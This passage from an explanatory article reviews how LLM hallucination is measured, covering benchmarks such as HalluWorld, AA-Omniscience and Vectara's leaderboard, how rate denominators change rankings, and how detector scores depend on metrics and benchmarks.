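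A separate label for ambiguous cases takes the most human work. Ding and colleagues use the label "Out-Dependent" for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Annotators had to find that knowledge online and save the page. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked the ambiguities in summaries and two experts then made the final decisions, which brought agreement to a kappa of about 0.73. The difficult examples in *Verifying the Verifiers* took about four minutes each. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid, two annotators would cost about $3.30 per example. Models can't yet do much of this work, because those that Ding and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, usually labeled Out-Dependent sentences as faithful.

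The extra label can change the result considerably. Ding and colleagues found 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries unfaithful and another 16% either Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Graders could therefore report a hallucination rate of 6% or about 22% for the same summaries, depending on whether they count the second group. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ties for seventh if questionable and benign ones count too.

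## What do tests in fully specified artificial worlds show?

A program that generates an artificial world can also grade answers to questions about it. Suppose a model receives a text description of a simulated room full of colored balls and has to count the blue ones. Because the program placed 14 blue balls in the room, it can mark "15" wrong without consulting a document, a search engine or an LLM judge. The designer can then hide part of the room, move a ball or add a sign with a false count, and ask again. If the designer changes only one thing, any real difference in the error rate must come from that change. The program can also generate new rooms, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

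*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this principle by most of the team behind the unified definition. It tested more than a dozen models in three settings. The gridworld is a map of square tiles where an agent walks around, opens doors and picks up objects. It has 839 questions across 33 levels. The chess setting has 350 questions of seven kinds, and the terminal setting has 529 questions about 110 software tasks on a Linux computer.

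| Setting | Reference world (W) | View (V) | Conflict policy (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | All tiles, objects and doors, the agent's past actions, and rules for movement, fire and flooding | What the agent has seen, in one of three text formats | The agent's own observations outrank signs and notice boards |
| Chess | The position, the moves so far and the rules | A drawing of the board, or only the list of moves | The drawing outranks a corrupted notation (implied) |
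| Terminal | Files, running processes and the commands executed | The terminal's text output, up to 60,000 characters | None stated, though newer output presumably outranks older |

Liu and colleagues call their questions "probes" and sort them into five types. Perceptual probes cover things in plain view, such as the color of a ball. Memory probes test whether the model can keep track of earlier observations, for instance after a river has carried objects downstream for six steps. Causal probes test whether it can predict the effects of an action or mechanism, such as which tiles a rising flood will leave passable. Uncertainty probes test whether it can identify questions the evidence doesn't settle, such as one about a sealed room it has never entered. Compound probes combine several of these skills, often in a tour of up to eight rooms. Chess has no uncertainty probes, because the position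 always determines the answer.

### Similar averages, different errors

The table shows error rates for two of the strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both used a medium amount of extended thinking, which is reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the rates are current only as of spring 2026.

| Probe type | Gridworld: GPT-5.5 / Opus 4.6 | Chess: GPT-5.5 / Opus 4.6 | Terminal: GPT-5.5 / Opus 4.6 |
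|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 22.7% | 0.9% / 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% / 3.8% | 0.0% / 2.1% | 2.8% / 10.2% |
| Causal | 25.3% / 25.2% | 1.0% / 48.0% | 0.9% / 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% / 3.4% | not tested | 23.1% / 39.4% |
| Compound | 2.7% / 4.7% | 0.0% / 6.0% | 1.9% / 9.4% |
| All probes | 5.0% / 6.4% | 0.3% / 24.7% | 5.9% / 15.7% |

GPT-5.5 has nearly the same overall rate in the gridworld and the terminal, but its weak points differ. It missed a quarter of the causal probes in the gridworld and almost none in the terminal, while the pattern was reversed for uncertainty probes. Probes of the same type can also require different work in each setting. A causal probe may require the model to simulate a flood in the gridworld, but in the terminal it may require identifying which error message would disappear if someone deleted a line of code.

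Model rankings also changed between settings. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest error rate in the gridworld, at 5.9%, but it missed 33.3% of the chess questions. OpenAI's older o3-mini did worse in the gridworld (8.1%) but much better at chess (18.7%). Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, erred on 9.3% of gridworld probes and 56.5% of terminal probes, the worst terminal result of any model.

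Some of the highest chess hallucination rates reflect little more than guessing. All the perceptual chess probes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether White can legally capture a certain pawn. GPT-4o got 51.3% of them wrong, about what a coin toss would produce. A 51% hallucination rate on these questions is therefore not comparable with a 51% rate on questions with many possible answers.

### The format of the view

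Because the program controls the view, Liu and colleagues could present the same room as a list of objects or as a grid drawn in text characters. The eight best-performing configurations had error rates 1 to 4 percentage points higher with drawings than with lists. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 18.8% with lists to 39.5% with drawings. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since a few levels came only as lists, but a gap that large suggests that many of GPT-4o-mini's "hallucinations" came from trouble reading the drawing.

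A third format adds earlier observations, and GPT-5.5's error rate with it was 21.3%. All the causal levels use this format, and they are the hardest in the gridworld, so the errors may be due to the difficulty of the levels rather than the format.

Liu and colleagues also write that drawings reduced every model's accuracy on a rotation task to nearly zero. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which GPT-5.5 missed only 0.4% of all perceptual probes, a set that includes the rotation task.

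### Extended thinking

Extended thinking greatly changed the error rate in chess but barely changed it in the gridworld. Each table cell gives the error rate without thinking, then with a medium amount of thinking.

| Model | Gridworld, all probes | Gridworld, causal | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.8% / 5.0% | 24.5% / 25.3% | 48.3% / 0.3% | 13.6% / 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% / 7.7% | 19.7% / 24.0% | 39.7% / 19.8% | 20.8% / 17.8% |
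| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% / 6.4% | 20.1% / 25.2% | 33.3% / 24.7% | not reported / 15.7% |

Both Claude models got worse on causal gridworld probes with more thinking, and Sonnet's hallucination rate rose further, to 27.1%, at the maximum setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. That may be true of the Claude models, but GPT-5.5's rate on these probes stayed between 24.5% and 25.9% at every setting.

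They also suggest that reasoning interferes with abstention in the terminal, because GPT-5.5 did worse on uncertainty probes with low or medium thinking than with none. The evidence is thin, since the rise from 19.2% to 23.1% amounts to four questions, and the rate fell to 15.7% with high thinking.

Unequal token limits also complicate comparisons between models. By default, Liu and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking, while models that don't think first got only 256 tokens for the whole answer. One chess probe requires counting the captures in a sequence of up to 88 moves, which is hard to work through in 256 tokens. Liu and colleagues concede that the gap between the two groups in the terminal environment is an upper bound on the difference in ability. The same caution seems appropriate for chess.

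### Signs that contradict what the agent sees

Liu and colleagues conclude that models "consistently privilege written testimony over direct observation". Their results support something weaker.

The most direct test is a level where a sign contains three false claims about a room the model can see. Liu and colleagues report that even strong models partly deferred to the sign, but they don't give the rates. The level isn't on their list of the hardest combinations of level and format, where at least five models had error rates of 20% or more, so at most four models can have done that badly. In another level, signs in later rooms contradict what the agent saw earlier. When the rooms were drawn as grids, GPT-5.5 erred on 8.0% of the probes, Opus 4.6 on 12.8% and GPT-4o-mini on 50.9%. Some of these errors probably had nothing to do with the signs, and there is no otherwise identical tour without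 signs for comparison.

The most surprising result is that Opus 4.6 made more errors when given an accurate notice board. On this level, a chain of mechanisms opens a gate, which then stays open permanently. Opus 4.6 erred on 42.0% of the probes with a board explaining the rule, compared with 28.4% without it. Liu and colleagues infer that written rules can disrupt a model's causal reasoning whether or not the rules are accurate. A related level has the same layout, but its board gives a false rule that the gate will lock again. The level also contains a correct annotation. The table shows the error rates of some of the models, without extended thinking for the Claude models.

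| Model | No board | Accurate board | False board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| o3 | 18.8% | 13.7% | 31.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 35.7% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 42.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

A model that relied on the board should do better with an accurate board than with none, and worse with a false one. Only three of the 15 configurations showed this pattern: GPT-4o-mini, o3 and GPT-5.4-mini. The accurate board lowered the error rate for eight configurations, raised it for five and left two unchanged. Too much reliance on text can't explain why Opus did worse with the accurate board than with the false one. The annotation on the false-board level may have helped, so the comparison with that level isn't clean. The samples are also small. Most of the printed rates for the level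 without a board are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per model, so Opus's increase would be about 11 answers.

Results from a twin level suggest another explanation for many of these errors. The twin has the same layout, but its gate does lock again when the agent removes a key. Without a board, GPT-4o erred on 56.2% of the probes when the gate stayed open and on only 8.8% when it locked again. It seems to have assumed in both levels that the gate would lock. Liu and colleagues expect the model to infer the rule from the mechanics, but they don't show that its observations reveal the rule before the probe. If the observations don't reveal it, the best answer would be "can't determine".

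### Did the models know which source to trust?

The policy that observation outranks signs appears in a footnote for readers. The appendices describe the signs and boards but include no prompt that gives the models this policy. The policy hardly needs stating when a sign denies the existence of a ball in plain view. But a board about how a gate works may not contradict anything the agent has seen, and then the policy doesn't determine whether the agent should believe it.

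The same difficulty affects one condition of the chess test, in which the model received a drawing of the position along with a standard one-line string (FEN) that had two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. The published description includes no instruction telling the model that the drawing is right and the string is wrong, so a model that noticed the mismatch would have had to guess which to use.

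Some weaker models improved with the corrupted string. When asked for a legal move after a long list of moves, with no board shown, GPT-4o failed 90% of the time without the string and 46% with it. This is probably because a string with two misplaced pieces still gives the correct squares for all the others, which is more than GPT-4o could work out from the moves. The test had no condition with a correct string, so its results can't separate the harm from the corruption from the benefit of having a string.

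Only one group of gridworld levels states how reliable its signs are: 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on the version. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested how small models use such statements. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source of stated accuracy r. If the source picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs, the hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

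> 3r / (1 − r).

A hint from a source that is right 80% of the time should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 12. If the source is right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance, the odds should stay the same, and if it is never right, they should fall to zero. Yet small versions of Qwen and Gemma became substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. They became less likely to choose an option when told that it was not the answer, so they could use negative information but didn't infer it from the stated accuracy. These models have only a few billion parameters, and the strongest models in HalluWorld made very few errors on uncertainty levels in the gridworld.

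Two other experiments suggest that it matters who settles the conflict. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) gave simulated actors the same false statement but assigned them different levels of trust in its source. Those assigned to trust the source performed about nine hundred futile actions per run, while those assigned to distrust it performed none. Because the trust levels were assigned, the result doesn't show that the actors could have judged the source themselves. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) leaves that judgment to the agent, which sees its own body in a mirror while a text gives the wrong body color. Several models completed the task much less often with the false text than without it, even though they had often looked at the relevant evidence.

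### False belief or failed calculation?

In the chess tests, GPT-5.5 missed 48.3% of the questions without thinking and 0.3% with it, although the boards, moves and rules were the same. A model that had a false picture of the rules would be unlikely to fix it by thinking for longer. More probably, it had the information it needed but hadn't done the calculation. This explanation fits the chess results better than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is "fundamentally a world-modeling failure".

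The formal rule counts any false claim as a hallucination, whether it comes from an unfinished calculation or a wrong assumption about whether a gate locks. The two errors need different fixes, though, because more room for reasoning helps only with the unfinished calculation. A designer could tell them apart by asking intermediate questions. If a model can place every piece after move 40 but miscounts the captures, the error is in the counting.

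Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for the difference inside a model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small gridworld where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the model's situation from its internal activations. Before the model began to reason, the classifiers always identified correctly whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they placed it within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time.

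After the model had reasoned, its position was harder to decode, and the classifiers came within one cell only 60.8% of the time. Yet the model's actions fitted the decoded beliefs better. Okcu and colleagues measured how much value the chosen action lost compared with the best action under those beliefs, and the average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on its information without giving it a clearer picture of the world. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

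This evidence comes from one small model on one map, and the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can read. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of any single failure. Still, the wall cases show that a wrong action isn't good evidence of a false belief.

### Where the truth is not computed

The terminal questions are an exception to the principle that a program determines the truth, because a language model wrote their answer key. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt real software tasks, choosing a weak model because it would leave long, messy records full of failures. GPT-5.4 then wrote questions and reference answers based on the terminal output and snapshots of the files. It also rated each question, and the team kept only those GPT-5.4 considered fully answerable and difficult. A fixed rule, rather than an LLM judge,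 compares the models' answers with the key. Liu and colleagues don't report a human audit of the key.

Some answers are facts about the record, such as which commands changed a folder's contents, and others are predictions. In one task, a script crashed because a setting had the wrong name, and one probe is about what would probably have happened if the agent had used the right name. The reference answer is that the script would have succeeded. Someone could check this by running the corrected script, but Liu and colleagues don't describe doing so.

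A language model can help build a test without deciding the answers. In *EvolveScaler* (2026), a model writes the simulator, but the program's state determines each reference answer when the events are replayed. *EnvSimBench* (2026) similarly replaces model-generated labels with programmatic ones, to avoid using one model's output to validate another's.

HalluWorld's uncertainty probes can mark a true claim as a hallucination, which conflicts with the formal rule. Suppose a model claims that a sealed room contains a red key, and the simulator has put one there. The claim is true in the reference world, so it isn't a hallucination under the rule. HalluWorld would still mark it as one, because the right answer is "can't determine". The benchmark is then grading whether the model's view justified the claim, which is worth measuring but isn't what the rule defines. The label could fit the rule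 if the answer were read as implying that the evidence shows a red key, but Liu and colleagues don't make that argument.

GPT-5.5's terminal rates imply 31 errors, 24 of them on uncertainty probes. Without those probes, its headline error rate would fall from 5.9% to about 1.6%.

Those 24 errors may not all be overconfident, either. Liu and colleagues say the correct response to the uncertainty probes is "cannot determine", but in both of the terminal examples they print, the correct answer is "contradicted". In one, the question is whether a saved model contains updates from training data, when the script had only counted the examples and never trained on them. A model that called the evidence insufficient would presumably have been marked as hallucinating, even though its mistake was being too cautious.

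### Snapshots, annotators and open-ended use

Benchmarks built from recordings of real agents are more realistic but somewhat less controlled. For MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in existing test environments, such as simulated offices and websites, and saved the input just before a decision where a hallucination was likely. Each model then chose the next action from the same saved input. In one case, a coworker asked which department had organized a meeting, which the agent had no way of knowing. GPT-4o answered anyway, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user.

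OpenAI's o4-mini judged the actions. GPT-4o hallucinated in 33.9% of the snapshots and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30.8%. But o4-mini agreed with human labels in only 75.6% of a sample of 160, so the three-point gap is weak evidence that the models differ. A snapshot also can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake on the next step.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 693 complete recordings and tests whether models can find the step that caused the failure. A recording counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the reference answer. This definition is much broader than a false belief about the environment, since it also covers arithmetic slips and missing tool calls. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. Ten annotators identified it with help from language models. Their initial agreement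 was 98.9% on whether a recording was hallucinated, but only 77.9% on the step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found the step 41.1% of the time. The team had deliberately made the test harder by discarding the recordings on which four language models fully agreed. In a simulator, a designer could replace much of the annotators' judgment by correcting one step at a time and rerunning the rest.

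Results from artificial worlds may not predict behavior elsewhere, since even within HalluWorld's gridworld they depend heavily on the setup. In an additional experiment, GPT-5.4-mini walked through the levels and the other models answered probes along the way. GPT-5.5, which had missed 5.0% in the main test, missed 27.4% when it had the conversation history of the walk and 40.7% when it saw the same states without it. Four other models also did significantly better with the history. Liu and colleagues present this as a benefit of navigating, but none of these models chose the route, so the benefit may come from having the record of earlier steps.

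Open-ended use differs even more, because the user doesn't supply a list of narrow questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate of 38.2% on the HalluHard benchmark, even with web search. That figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-5.5's 5.0%, because the model is older and the test is of a different kind, but it is a reason not to treat the gridworld rate as a forecast for open-ended use.

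HalluWorld's questions have answers such as a number, a location or a legal move, which a program can grade without extracting claims. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a model adds false details that the question didn't call for. The free-form chess commentary that Liu and colleagues discuss in their paper on the definition would reveal such details, but a person or program would first have to extract its claims.

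## When can hallucination rates from different benchmarks be compared?

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 80 right, gets 18 wrong and declines 2, while model B gets 40 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Benchmark designers calculate a hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by one of at least three totals. In the table, C is the number of correct answers, I the number of incorrect answers and N the number of questions the model declined.

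| Wrong answers as a share of | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | I / (C + I + N) | 18% | 20% |
| Attempts | I / (C + I) | 18% | 33% |
| Questions not answered correctly | I / (I + N) | 90% | 33% |

With the same answers, Model A is slightly ahead on the first measure, well ahead on the second and far behind on the third.

A user who wants to know how often a model will answer such questions falsely needs the rate of false answers among all questions. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the rate among attempted questions. The rate among questions not answered correctly roughly measures bluffing, since it shows how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

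The choice of denominator also matters for real models. On PreciseWikiQA, from HalluLens, GPT-4o answered 45% of the questions it attempted incorrectly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% incorrectly, but Llama declined far more often. Wrong answers would be 43% of all questions for GPT-4o and 8% for Llama. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they would be 91% for GPT-4o and 9% for Llama.

The denominator also affects how much each kind of improvement lowers the rate. If model A learned the answers to 10 of the questions it got wrong, its rate would fall from 18% to 8% of all questions, but only from 90% to 80% of questions not answered correctly. If it declined those 10 questions instead, its rate would again fall to 8% of all questions, but to 40% of those not answered correctly. A developer could therefore lower the latter rate faster by teaching the model to abstain than by teaching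 it the answers.

The rate of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly doesn't depend on how many easy questions the benchmark contains. If the designer removed 40 questions that model A had answered correctly, the model's wrong answers would rise to 30% of all questions and 31% of attempts, but they would still be 90% of the questions not answered correctly. The drawback is that a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100%.

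Readers can convert between the rates if they also know the model's accuracy. A model with accuracy a and a hallucination rate of h among the questions it didn't get right gave wrong answers to h × (1 − a) of all questions. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate on one test as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. Those figures can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies to the remaining 46% of questions, so the model was wrong on about 40% of the whole test.

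### High hallucination rates with few wrong answers

That test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, derived from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company released a version with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and declined answers. The company also publishes a net score, the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones per 100 questions.

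The table gives results for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable at maximum effort. The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The wrong-answer figures for these two versions are calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate, while the one for Fable 5.2 is calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
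|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, v1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 25% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Fable 5.1, v1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 26% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Fable 5.2, v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 13% | about 57% | 67 |

The published hallucination rate rose by 9 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The newer model attempted more questions, giving 1.8 more wrong answers and 1.8 more right answers per hundred questions asked.

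The grading of partial answers also affects the hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, but its correct and wrong answers add up to 91.0%. The other 2.4% were presumably partial answers, which are included in the rate's denominator but not counted as hallucinations. If a stricter grader counted them as wrong, the rate would rise from 72.6% to about 80%.

Some of the models with the lowest hallucination rates are very small. On v1.1, two configurations of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%, which has 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%. Models this small can't know much about law or medicine, so they must get their low rates by declining nearly every question they can't answer.

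Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two leaders, gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But its net score is outside the top three, so it's at most 64. With so few wrong answers, it therefore got at most about 66% of the questions right, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2. Which model is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

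Some changes in hallucination rate are large enough that the choice of denominator hardly matters. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This rate is measured over questions not answered correctly, and Astra had fewer of those, so its wrong answers must have fallen by at least 45%. Because its correct answers also rose, wrong answers fell as a share of all questions and of attempted questions too.

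One could fairly call Claude Opus 5 either more reliable or more prone to hallucination than Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If the 7 points refer to the net score, the number of correct answers per hundred questions rose by seven more than the number of wrong answers.

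Even Artificial Analysis combines the two measures in more than one way. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. With these weights, Fable 5.1's results on the old questions would earn about 0.3 index points less than Fable 5's, although their net scores are level. A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for its hallucination rate.

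### Tests with different sources of truth

Hallucination rates can be converted between benchmarks only if the denominator is the sole difference. The benchmarks below also differ in what counts as true and what information the model has access to.

| Benchmark | Reference world | View | Conflict policy | Denominator of the headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Answer key from academic and industry sources | The question | The key decides | Questions not answered correctly |
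| PreciseWikiQA | Wikipedia | The question | Wikipedia decides | Attempts |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer key checked against web sources | The question | The designers removed questions whose sources they couldn't reconcile | Both all questions and attempts, combined in an F1 |
| Vectara's leaderboard | The supplied article | The article | The article decides | Summaries the model wrote |
| HalluWorld | Mostly a simulator's state | Part of that state, as text | In the gridworld, observations outrank signs | All questions |

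SimpleQA Verified's headline metric is F1 rather than a hallucination rate. Model A would score 81% and model B 50%, but readers can't tell from F1 alone how many answers were wrong.

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models by how faithfully they summarize. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the original leaderboard used Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, to label the summaries. The company later introduced a larger and harder set of articles. Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate only over the articles the model summarized, and separately reports what share of the articles that was.

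This makes rates hard to compare when models refuse different articles. Suppose one model summarizes all 100 articles and hallucinates in 10 summaries, for a rate of 10%. Another declines the 20 hardest articles and hallucinates in 5 of the other 80, for a rate of about 6%. If 6 of the first model's 10 hallucinations were in its summaries of those 20 articles, it hallucinated in only 4 of the 80 that both models summarized, a rate of 5%. The first model therefore ranks lower even though it did better on the shared articles. Readers can see that this problem may exist if the answer rate is published, and comparing models only on shared articles would remove it.

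There is little reason to expect Vectara's ranking to match AA-Omniscience's. A small model that knows little about medicine can still repeat a medical article accurately. A more knowledgeable model might add a true detail that the article leaves out, which Vectara's criterion would count against the model. A reversal of this kind occurred in the FACTS tests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro when both had a document but lower when both answered from memory.

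Some benchmarks have no hallucination rate but count hallucinations in another score. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which judges compare finished documents with the source files. A document that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. A model could fail many of these tasks even if nearly all its claims were true.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

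Vectara's rates come from a detector, a program that marks text as hallucinated, and researchers test detectors on benchmarks of their own. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score describes the pairing of that detector with that benchmark. They define the score of a detector d on a benchmark B, here in slightly simplified notation, as

> S(d; B) = the average of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) over D, where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

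D is the benchmark's distribution of test items. Each item has an input x, an output y, the available evidence E and a correct label ℓ. The detector takes x, y and E and returns a result in its own format, such as a probability or a list of false claims. A conversion step, Π, turns that result into a predicted label ℓ̂ of the kind the benchmark uses, for example by flagging the whole answer if the probability is above 0.5. The metric μ measures how well ℓ̂ matches ℓ.

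Only d belongs to the detector, so changing the test items, the conversion step, the labels or the metric can change the score even if the detector stays the same. Belikova and Rykov sort these differences along three axes.

| Axis | What it describes | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | The unit that gets a label | A whole response, a stretch of text (a span), a claim, or several of these |
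| Provenance | How the hallucinations arose | Natural, deliberately provoked (semi-natural), or synthetic |
| Typology | The distinctions between labels | Hallucinated or not, relation to the evidence, or types of error specific to a task |

A program can turn marked spans into a verdict on the whole response by flagging any response with at least one marked span, but it can't turn a verdict into marked spans, because the verdict doesn't show where the error is.

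How a benchmark gets its errors affects which kinds it contains. RAGTruth collects mistakes that models made while doing ordinary tasks. PsiloQA, a semi-natural benchmark, withholds the text a model needs to answer, so it contains an unusually large number of fabricated answers. Synthetic errors can carry traces of how they were made, and a detector may learn to spot those traces. Benchmarks are also easy to misclassify. Belikova and Rykov, for example, class FavaBench as synthetic, although its test answers are ordinary model responses.

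Benchmarks rarely sort hallucinations into exactly the same categories. RAGTruth's category for "baseless" information corresponds roughly to two categories in FavaBench, "invented" and "unverifiable". A detector's score on RAGTruth's category therefore can't be compared directly with its score on either FavaBench category.

### The same annotations, from 0.071 to 0.750

Belikova and Rykov also measured how much the choice of metric alone can affect results. They used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several annotators marked the hallucinated spans in each output. For each example, they treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains only the characters that more than half of the other annotators marked, and the union reference contains every character that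 any of them marked.

The metrics disagree because they score partial overlap differently. Suppose a summary falsely states that the Eiffel Tower "opened in 1899". An annotator marks only "1899", but the reference span is "opened in 1899". Exact span F1 gives no credit because the boundaries differ. Character F1 gives 0.44 because the annotator marked 4 of the phrase's 14 characters and nothing outside it. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives full credit because the marked text lies entirely inside the reference.

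| Metric | Majority reference | Union reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| DetEval-1D, which accepts split or merged spans with enough overlap | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| Character IoU (shared characters divided by all marked characters) | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| CLEval-1D, which counts characters and penalizes splits | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

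With the union as the reference, the same human annotations score anywhere from 0.071 to 0.750, so the low scores don't come from a poor detector. A detector that scored 0.25 on exact spans against the majority might be nearly as close to the consensus as a typical annotator, but a character F1 of 0.25 would be bad.

Using the union as the reference tends to raise Span Coverage F1, because a larger reference is more likely to contain any given mark. The metric is also easy to exploit. Belikova and Rykov found that marking a single character inside each reference span gives a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the hallucinated text on average. They recommend reporting the metric alongside a measure of overlap.

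### How common the hallucinations are

A detector's score can also reflect how many of the test answers are hallucinated. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers by four small models, 200 for each of three question sets. The study labeled 93% of the TruthfulQA answers as hallucinated, compared with 74% for Natural Questions and 2.5% for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

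Cherif chose a threshold for each method on one question set and applied it to the others. Detection F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that the method flags. The table gives the average over the six methods. The last row gives the F1 from flagging every answer, which is 2p / (1 + p) when a share p of the answers is hallucinated.

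| Threshold chosen on | Tested on ARC-Challenge | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif concludes that transfer from one domain to another depends mainly on differences in how common hallucinations are, rather than on differences between methods. The last row supports this. Flagging everything would have scored higher than the 0.82 and 0.85 shown there, so those scores may not reflect successful transfer.

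AUROC, another common metric, is the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random clean one. It doesn't depend directly on how common hallucinations are. The methods had their highest average AUROC on ARC-Challenge (0.660), the question set that looked hardest by F1, followed by TruthfulQA (0.600) and Natural Questions (0.545). However, the ARC-Challenge figure depends on only five hallucinated answers. The labels there may also be too lenient, because an error rate of 2.5% is surprisingly low for models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on questions chosen to be difficult.

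The same arithmetic distorts the hallucination rates that detectors measure. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. It will measure a true rate of 2.5% as 21.5%, and a true rate of 93% as about 76%. Models that rarely hallucinate will look much worse than they are, and models that usually hallucinate will look somewhat better.

### When a comparison is justified

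Belikova and Rykov say two benchmarks can be compared only if they are sufficiently compatible in what they target, their unit, labels, conversion step, metric and test items. Comparing models' rates also requires the same reference world, view and conflict policy, and the same rule for claims the reference doesn't mention, since changing that rule alone can multiply an error rate. Few pairs of published benchmarks meet all these conditions, but weaker comparisons are often possible.

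| What differs | What a reader can still compare |
|---|---|
| Only the denominator | The rates, after conversion, if both teams publish their counts |
| Only the questions, drawn from the same pool | The rates, within sampling error |
| The difficulty of the questions, or the benchmark's version | Changes between models within each version, and rankings with caution |
| The judge | Rankings, if the judges' errors affect all models about equally |
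| The reference world, view or conflict policy | Whether a model does well on both, but not the sizes of the rates |

Designers can partly test whether scores from two sets of questions are comparable by running the same models on both. Artificial Analysis did this with the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience v1.1. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so a score on the public questions is a good estimate of the score on the private ones.

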